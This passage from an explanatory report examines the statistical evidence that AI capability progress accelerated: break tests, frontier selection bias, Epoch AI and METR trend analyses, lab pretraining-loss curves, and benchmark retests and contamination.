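To be significant, a change in one coefficient has to be about 1.9 times its standard error if the break date is fixed, and 2.9 times if the date is found by searching the middle 70% of the series. Someone who searched that range but kept the lower threshold would find a significant break in roughly 40% of long series with no break.

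Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, showed how much this matters for US economic output from 1948 to 1987. A conventional test found significant breaks in the trend at five dates. Christiano then generated 1,000 artificial series with an unbroken trend and searched each one for its strongest break. The usual threshold for his statistic, which is scaled differently from W, was 3.1, but the correct threshold after a search was 10.2. The strongest break in the real data had a value of 6.14, and just over 40% of the artificial series had a higher one.

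Christiano also points out that people often choose a date by eye or because of a known event, such as the 1973 oil shock. The release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 is a similar event. An analyst who tests only that date hasn't searched thousands of dates, but might well have picked another event if the scores had turned upwards around that one.

Andrews's table doesn't strictly apply to a trend line that bends without a gap. Hansen shows that the thresholds for such lines depend on the data, and recommends simulating them. The analyst fits a straight line, multiplies each of its errors by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and treats the result as a new series with no bend. Searching thousands of these series for a bend shows how large W gets by chance. Hansen tested whether US growth slows once government debt passes some level. W was 5.66, which would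 be significant if the level had been chosen in advance, but the simulated p-value was 0.15. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends simulated thresholds even where tables are available.

### How one early outlier distorts the trend

These tests also assume that a lucky score affects only one data point. On a frontier curve, a lucky early score also removes the records that would have followed it. The fitted line then starts too high and rises too slowly, so normal progress later looks like an acceleration.

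GPT-4 may be an example. If it had scored 120.8 on the ECI, the lower end of its 90% interval, instead of 126.2, its June 2023 version (121.9) and GPT-4 Turbo (126.0) would also have set records. The slope of the records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be 7.0 points a year instead of 2.3. The later slope is 14 points a year, so the speed-up would shrink from sixfold to twofold.

One remedy is to resample the full list of models and pick out the records again each time. With a list of 149 models, each model is missing from about 37% of the resamples. When a record-setting model is missing, models it had kept off the frontier can enter. Another remedy is to fit the trend to all the labs' main releases, whether or not they set records. Epoch AI has used both methods.

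### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly an acceleration could be detected from benchmark scores. In their simulations, ability rises steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises two, four or eight times as fast. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%. Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' abilities from these scores alone, fitted a two-piece line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

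With moderate noise, a doubling of speed became detectable within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

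The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where ability rose at a constant rate. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence even if the method never missed a real acceleration. If the chance of an acceleration was 10% beforehand, an alarm would raise it to only about 23%.

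The short delay and the many false alarms probably have the same cause. Soon after a breakpoint, the new slope is estimated from only a few models, so the ratio varies widely and can easily cross the threshold by chance. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest using it to flag cases for further study. The simulations also contain a single sharp bend, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

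On real data, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 per year in the index's original units, a factor of 1.95. The threshold was a factor of 2, so the method would not have flagged the speed-up that later analyses supported.

### The bend of April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 149 models released since December 2021, only 17 of which were on the frontier. It tried 5,000 breakpoints across the middle 80% of the dates, and the best-fitting one was 8 April 2024. The slope nearly doubled there, from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year.

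Epoch AI used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, to check whether the bend improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. Both penalise a model for each parameter it adds, and lower values are better. The two-piece line had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line. AIC adds 2 points per parameter and the two-piece line has two more parameters, so without the penalty the difference is 5.2 + 4 = 9.2. In long series this difference follows the same distribution as W, and 9.2 is just above Andrews's threshold of 9.11 for a search over the middle 80%.

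That comparison is only a guide, because a line that bends without a gap needs a lower threshold than Andrews's and a series of only 17 points needs a higher one. A rough calculation that allows for both differences, assuming evenly spaced scores with independent normal noise, gives a p-value of about 4%. Under the same assumptions, the two-piece line would beat a straight one on AIC in about a third of series with no bend, and on BIC in about a sixth, so a win on either criterion is weaker evidence of a bend than it seems.

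Epoch AI also resampled the 17 frontier scores 2,000 times. The two-piece line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two scores. But the resamples come from data that already contain the bend, so they can't show how often a straight trend would produce one.

Resampling the models and picking out the frontier again each time gave wide 90% intervals:

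| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The ratio's entire interval is above 1, so these data favour some speed-up, but they leave its size very uncertain. METR's time horizon, analysed in the same way, accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

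The early scores are the weakest part of the analysis. To cover the years before 2023, Epoch AI had to include models with as few as three benchmark results, although every model on the frontier had at least four. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, has an estimated score of 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. Epoch AI advises caution with such scores but reports that excluding pre-2023 models did not substantially change its conclusions.

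### Eight curves and four measures

The December analysis compared a straight line with a bent one, but not with a smooth curve that steepens gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that allow progress to speed up.

This time it judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months, then added the next score and repeated. An extra parameter always improves the fit to past scores, but it can make forecasts worse if it captures only noise.

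Epoch AI fitted the eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The separate lines did best on these three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a slope two to three times as steep. These conclusions held when Epoch AI replaced the record holders with the three leading labs' main releases or with daily values of the frontier.

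WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a modest change in slope.

The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and labs have worked hard to improve their models' performance in them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The measures also overlap, because FrontierMath and two other problem sets in the mathematics index are also part of the ECI. Their agreement is therefore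 weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Several of the smooth curves forecast almost as well as the separate lines. Epoch AI tested this by leaving out one score at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and checking whether a different curve came out best. It concluded that the data can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters mainly for predicting the future. Separate lines imply a constant pace from now on, an exponential curve implies a pace that keeps rising, and a hyperbola reaches infinity on a specific date.

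### When a jump looks like an acceleration

A line that bends without a gap can't represent a jump. If ability jumps once and then returns to its old slope, the fit has to make up the difference with a steeper second piece. Suppose the scores follow a slope of b per period without noise, jump by J, and then continue at slope b. If the first piece follows the old trend and the bend is at the last score before the jump, least squares gives the second piece a slope of

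b + 3J/(2n + 1),

where n is the number of scores since the jump. For a true slope of 2 and a jump of 4:

| Scores since the jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

After two scores, progress seems to have more than doubled in speed, although the underlying slope never changed. This apparent speedup fades as more scores come in, whereas a real acceleration would keep the fitted slope high. Fitting two lines that don't have to meet also helps, because the gap between them measures the jump and the difference in their slopes measures the acceleration.

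Epoch AI's September 2026 update fits separate lines in this way and finds gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The jump was about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The jump alone can't explain the later gains. By 9 June 2026, the non-reasoning line would have reached 143.7, or 148.4 with the jump added. The reasoning line had reached 162.0, so its steeper slope accounts for the remaining 13.6 points. The slope hasn't flattened over time either. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 ten months later, the record rose 14.9 points a year.

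The jump may also explain why the two-piece fits put the change several months before the first reasoning model. The September reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024. A fit whose pieces have to meet would tend to bend around then, even if nothing changed until September. Labs overtaking one another could also explain the early date.

It is less certain that reasoning caused the acceleration, because non-reasoning models sped up as well. Their five records from September 2024 to February 2025 rise by 9.5 points a year, compared with 2.3 for the previous five, though each rate is based on only five scores. Epoch AI counts every model from March 2025 on as a reasoning model, so any comparison using later data is between two periods rather than two kinds of model. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because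 labs also began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

A claim that progress sped up again in late 2025, as METR estimates for Anthropic, requires evidence of a second break in the trend. The thresholds in Andrews's table apply only to a search for one break. According to *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, the threshold for the total improvement in fit rises with each additional break allowed, and there are special tests for when the number of breaks is unknown.

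## The acceleration reports of 2026

The main evidence for a second break comes from data that labs had kept private. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that drew on the scores of unreleased Anthropic models. Later that month OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and Anthropic released its own in December. All three datasets suggest that progress sped up, but they measure different things and the date of the speedup varies. It is October 2025 in Anthropic's benchmark scores and February 2026 in OpenAI's text prediction figures.

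### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark scores also covered unreleased models. METR did not test those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

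METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no change, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models, as Brinsa points out, or for the choice of October 2025 as the dividing date. Other analysis choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

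| Analysis | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR, main fit | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Claude Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| Ordinary ECI, Anthropic's public models up to June 2026 | 1.5 |

Every figure is above 1, so some speed-up at Anthropic is likely. But most of these analyses reuse the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

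METR says the 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The ratio also depends on the earlier slope, which is its denominator. dprkay estimates the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. Dividing that by the ratio of 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 18 points a year, the ratio of the recent trend to the normal pace would be 1.6.

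Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the highest scores the least certain.

The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true figure is just above or just below 2. Anthropic nevertheless stated in a public report in August that AI gave its research a significant boost, but still less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

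Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. The AECI chart stayed in the published version, so others could redraw it. METR's overall judgment rests on more than that chart, but METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

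### A jump at Claude Mythos or a lasting acceleration

Anthropic had already calculated slope ratios in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the larger Mythos models, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars.

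At that stage, a single jump explained the data well, since a new, larger model had scored far above the trend while the Opus line had continued much as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power than the usual trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump larger on the company's index than on Epoch AI's independent tests.

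A slope ratio near 2 can't by itself rule out a one-off jump, because a permanent rise of J points also makes a fitted bent line steeper after the bend, by 3J/(2n + 1) points per period when there are n scores after the bend. Suppose Anthropic's true slope stayed at 13.6 points a year, a new model came out every two months, and the first of these raised scores permanently by 5.8 points.

| Models since the jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
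|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent slope ratio | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

After four models, the jump alone would produce a ratio of 1.9, the same as METR's main estimate. METR's dividing date is earlier than Mythos Preview, so METR's ratio would not follow these figures exactly, but it should also fall as more models are released.

Unreleased models help because they add scores from after the jump without the wait for new releases, and because they make the results depend less on which models Anthropic chose to release. Mowshowitz considers a single step at Mythos a valid reading of the public models, but not once the internal ones are included. The estimate rose from about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model to 1.9 in METR's assessment, when it should have fallen if there had been only a jump.

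That is evidence for a lasting acceleration, but the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. The unreleased models may also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them each share a date with a public model, and dprkay infers that each pair consists of different versions of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If pretraining went unusually well for a shared base model, both versions would score higher, so their scores are not independent measurements of the trend.

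The dates assigned to unreleased models also matter. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. If a fit dated public models by their later release, the unreleased ones would look too far ahead. At 29 points a year, a six-week difference amounts to 3.3 points, more than half of Mythos Preview's height above the old line.

A jump and an acceleration can also both be real, as in dprkay's two fits. In the account dprkay prefers, the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. But each additional change in pace needs more data to support it.

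### The cause of Anthropic's speed-up

Better research tools, more staff and a new training method could all produce the same slope ratio. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is a judgment based on interviews and internal data, and METR could not have derived it from the scores alone.

The scores and compute records rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR is confident of this, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A one-off increase in the size of Anthropic's largest model is harder to rule out, and dprkay thinks METR's statement may apply only to the change in slope.

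The timing complicates the case that AI assistance caused the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the slope first changed. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and nostalgebraist suspects that the reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI in 2024 arrived late. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster, because experiments still have to wait for training runs, and many experiments fail.

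### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data measure something different from benchmark performance. In pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

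OpenAI published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on the same text from its own codebase, which was held out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these losses for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it.

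The factor of seven is less certain than the break. It ranges from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's findings. The early slope is so close to zero that small changes to it greatly change the ratio. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and an early slope of 0.016 would give ten.

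*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the two slopes to the loss, which hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026, the month of the fitted break. An unreleased model that Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit has an even lower loss.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may have made the early slope too flat. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. That increase could offset real progress in 2024 and so inflate the ratio. A tokenizer change could explain the fall since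 February 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that there is little held-out text.

### Why selection affects loss less than benchmark records

Cotra and colleagues fitted their line to released models whether or not they set a record, so a lucky early score can't remove later models from the data, as it can on a frontier curve. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. A curve of best scores would therefore have been flat for most of that time and placed the break later.

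Loss also gives a lab fewer ways to pick a favourable result. The model doesn't write an answer, so the lab has no reasoning effort or agent software to choose, and repeated measurements of the same model vary very little. Pretraining a frontier model is expensive, so a lab can't make hundreds of full-scale attempts and keep the best.

The noise from the choice of text can be small even for a modest sample. If the text contained 100,000 independent tokens and the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 1.5/√100,000 = 0.0047. The best of ten equally good models would then look 0.007 better than it was, about 5% of a year's improvement since the break. Because all models are tested on the same text, their errors would be correlated, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut the bias to 0.002. A real text would need more than 100,000 tokens to be this precise,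 because neighbouring tokens are related.

Some selection remains, because OpenAI chose the text, the measure, when to publish, and how large its released models would be. A larger model usually has a lower loss. OpenAI had already reached the level of GPT-5.5 with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, so part of the later fall may reflect which models it chose to build and release.

A steeper fall in loss also doesn't mean that ability rose seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, so it doesn't show up in the loss of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning).

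### Delayed research at OpenAI

In gw's proposed explanation, the break is real but temporary, and came from a two-year backlog of pretraining research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI also had computing power that it had not been able to use, and several increases in scale followed quickly.

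gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, which leaves enough time for the sequence gw describes. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis.

If gw is right, the factor of seven is too large, because the delay made the first slope too low and the catching up made the second too high. The slopes that Cotra and colleagues fitted imply that loss fell by 0.044 in the two years before the break and by about 0.117 in the nine months after it. The average over the whole 2.75 years is about 0.06 a year, almost three times the earlier slope but little more than a third of the later one. A lab that had done the same research without a delay might have improved at roughly that average rate throughout.

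If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up the delayed research and spare computing power, whereas the steep slope should last if research itself has become faster. Nine months of data isn't enough to tell which is true, because several increases in scale close together look much like a lasting change in slope.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's data provide a partial check, since a backlog at OpenAI should not affect them. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

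This supports part of gw's account. Anthropic, which had no long flat stretch, shows a weaker break than OpenAI, as one would expect if the flat stretch had exaggerated OpenAI's break. But if Anthropic's loss really fell faster in 2026, OpenAI's backlog can't explain that, and a cause common to both labs becomes more likely.

The two curves can't show which lab has the better base models, because the labs measured loss on different texts and some texts are easier to predict than others. Comparing slopes has the same problem, since an improvement that lowers the loss by 0.1 on one text may lower it by 0.05 on another. It is safer to compare the ratio of each lab's later slope to its earlier slope, as long as each lab kept its text and method fixed.

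### Time horizons and real work

METR also updated its evaluations of public models in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence that models are quickly improving at abilities relevant to AI research, and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update uses both time horizons and a combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

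For a test of acceleration, the rate at which time horizons double matters more than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

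The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger human experts, which would cause such an error. Those experts would have finished faster than typical ones, so the models' horizons would be growing faster than measured.

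Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range the relation is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

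Models that improve steadily will seem to accelerate as they pass through that easy range and to slow down when they leave it. This could have contributed to the 2024 speed-up. It is a poor explanation for a speed-up in 2026, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 293 minutes, far beyond that range.

Models look less impressive in data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by ECI scores. For the frontier as of 1 September, ECI scores imply 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

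If benchmarks overstated every model by the same factor, the slope would not change. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If so, progress on benchmarks has outpaced progress on real work. But four months is a short period, and the tasks were not fixed. If employees give better models harder jobs, the success rate at a given task length can stay low even as the models improve.

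### Why the capability indices did not bend with the loss

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in general capability in February 2026 on either the ECI or the MCI, though one might be expected if base models began improving so much faster then. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns one company's scores and an earlier date.

In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. A model's test results depend on both its base model and how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before it answers. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in using them can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before 2026. Kaplan similarly notes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI but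 had almost no effect on loss.

This explanation fits the years when capability improved but loss did not. It fits 2026 only if gains from the use of output tokens slowed just as the base models began to improve faster. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, and better base models contributed 1 of those points before the break and 7 after it. The contribution from better use of output tokens would have to fall from 13 points to 7. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reasoning had run out. The index can't separate the two contributions. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in one of its notes, which receive less review than its research reports.

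The indices may also have sped up by too little to detect. If the ECI slope had risen from 14 to 20 points a year in February 2026, the frontier would have been 4.5 points above the old trend by November. Epoch AI's prediction interval extended 6 points above the trend at that date, so a typical record would have landed inside it.

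## Retesting a record and weighing the evidence

A retest on new tasks can show how much of a record was luck, but scores also fall when the new tasks are harder or when the model saw the old ones in training.

### Regression to the mean

In the 1880s, Francis Galton found that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less so than they are. Record scores behave in the same way. A record holder usually had both high ability and good luck, and only the ability carries over to a new test. A model that first scored X should therefore get, on average, the shrinkage estimate of its ability:

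expected retest score = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (X − μ).

As before, μ and τ² are the mean and variance of true ability, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Single retests scatter around this estimate with a standard deviation of σ × √(1 + τ²/(τ² + σ²)).

In the earlier example of 100 models that average 80% on 500 tasks, the best model scored 87.5%, and its estimated ability after shrinkage was 84.8%. On 500 new tasks it should score 84.8%, give or take 2.3 points. It has an 88% chance of scoring below its old score, even though its estimated ability is almost 5 points above average.

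Rerunning the old tasks removes less of the luck than testing on new ones. If half of the noise variance came from the choice of tasks, the same model would average 86.2% in a rerun. A lab that repeats its record on the same tasks has shown only that the model's answers are fairly stable.

When both models take a new test, the lead should also shrink, but towards the gain the trend predicts rather than zero. With the same 0.64 fraction, a 3-point lead where the trend predicted 1 point should shrink to 1 + 0.64 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points.

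### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In the best-known retest in machine learning, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on the smaller CIFAR-10.

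The ranking hardly changed, though. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Chance can't explain such drops, because 10,000 new images determine a score to within about 1 point. Years of tuning to the old images are also an unlikely cause. Later models had gone through more tuning, so they would have lost more if tuning were the cause, but each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of tuning that had inflated all scores equally.

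Recht and colleagues favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. Crowd workers had judged whether each image showed the object it was supposed to show. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the researchers kept only the images that most workers agreed on, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original test's level of agreement.

That matching step was also subject to regression to the mean. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some images had high agreement by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues remeasured the agreement and corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

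A record holder's drop on a new test means little until it is compared with other models' drops. If all of them lose 11 points, the new test is probably harder. If the record holder loses 5 points more than models with similar scores, luck or familiarity with the old test becomes a better explanation.

### Language models on changed and new tasks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) retested two language models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark after other researchers had slightly changed the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. If the changed tasks were unrelated to the originals, these drops would be about 2.5 and 1.9 standard errors. Because the two sets overlap, the true standard errors are smaller. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points, a change well within the noise.

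The drops are notable because DeepSWE's developer wrote its tasks from scratch to limit leaks into training data, according to Epoch AI. Models can still become tuned to a benchmark after its release. But some of the changed tasks may be harder, and two models are too few to tell whether that explains the drops.

Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, tested eight models on the old and new versions of its own benchmark, which grades whether a code change is good enough to merge. The scores below come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

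| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two leaders kept their places and moved further ahead of the rest, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. It lost 5 points more than the three models just below it, an excess that needs explaining. The retest is not clean, however, because the new reference solutions change 67% more files on average. SWE-2 may just handle large tasks less well.

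### What contamination adds to luck

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers get into a model's training data. Luck averages zero and shrinks as tests get longer, but contamination almost always raises the score, and neither more runs nor more tasks from the same source will remove it. The fall in a score from an old test to a new one has three parts:

drop = luck in the first score + gain from contamination + extra difficulty of the new tasks,

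apart from the noise in the retest. Models that can't have seen the old tasks provide an estimate of the third part.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed results on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, rewording alone lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points, so the raw drop would have made every model look contaminated. After subtracting this effect, they found that models deliberately trained on the test questions had gained 18.7 points on average.

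The original and reworded questions gave almost the same ranking of 47 public models, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 points over others. But these models date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. A single contaminated model can also take first place even when the overall ranking is stable.

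*CoEval* (2026) produced such a case on purpose. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters memorised 200 public science questions and outranked GPT-4o mini on them. When the models were tested on fresh questions, they ranked in the expected order again.

A case from 2026 is harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce 96% of HumanEval's problems and solutions word for word, including a typo in the original. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of the four. Counting every question it could reproduce as wrong lowered its average to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, while two of the others lost less than 2 points.

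That correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. It correctly answered about 97% of the remaining questions and 99% of those it could reproduce (calculated from the published scores). On the mathematics test GSM8K, the figures are 86% and 92%. Only a test with new questions could show whether the model could have answered nearly as many questions without the leak, or had memorised more than the strict word-for-word check could detect.

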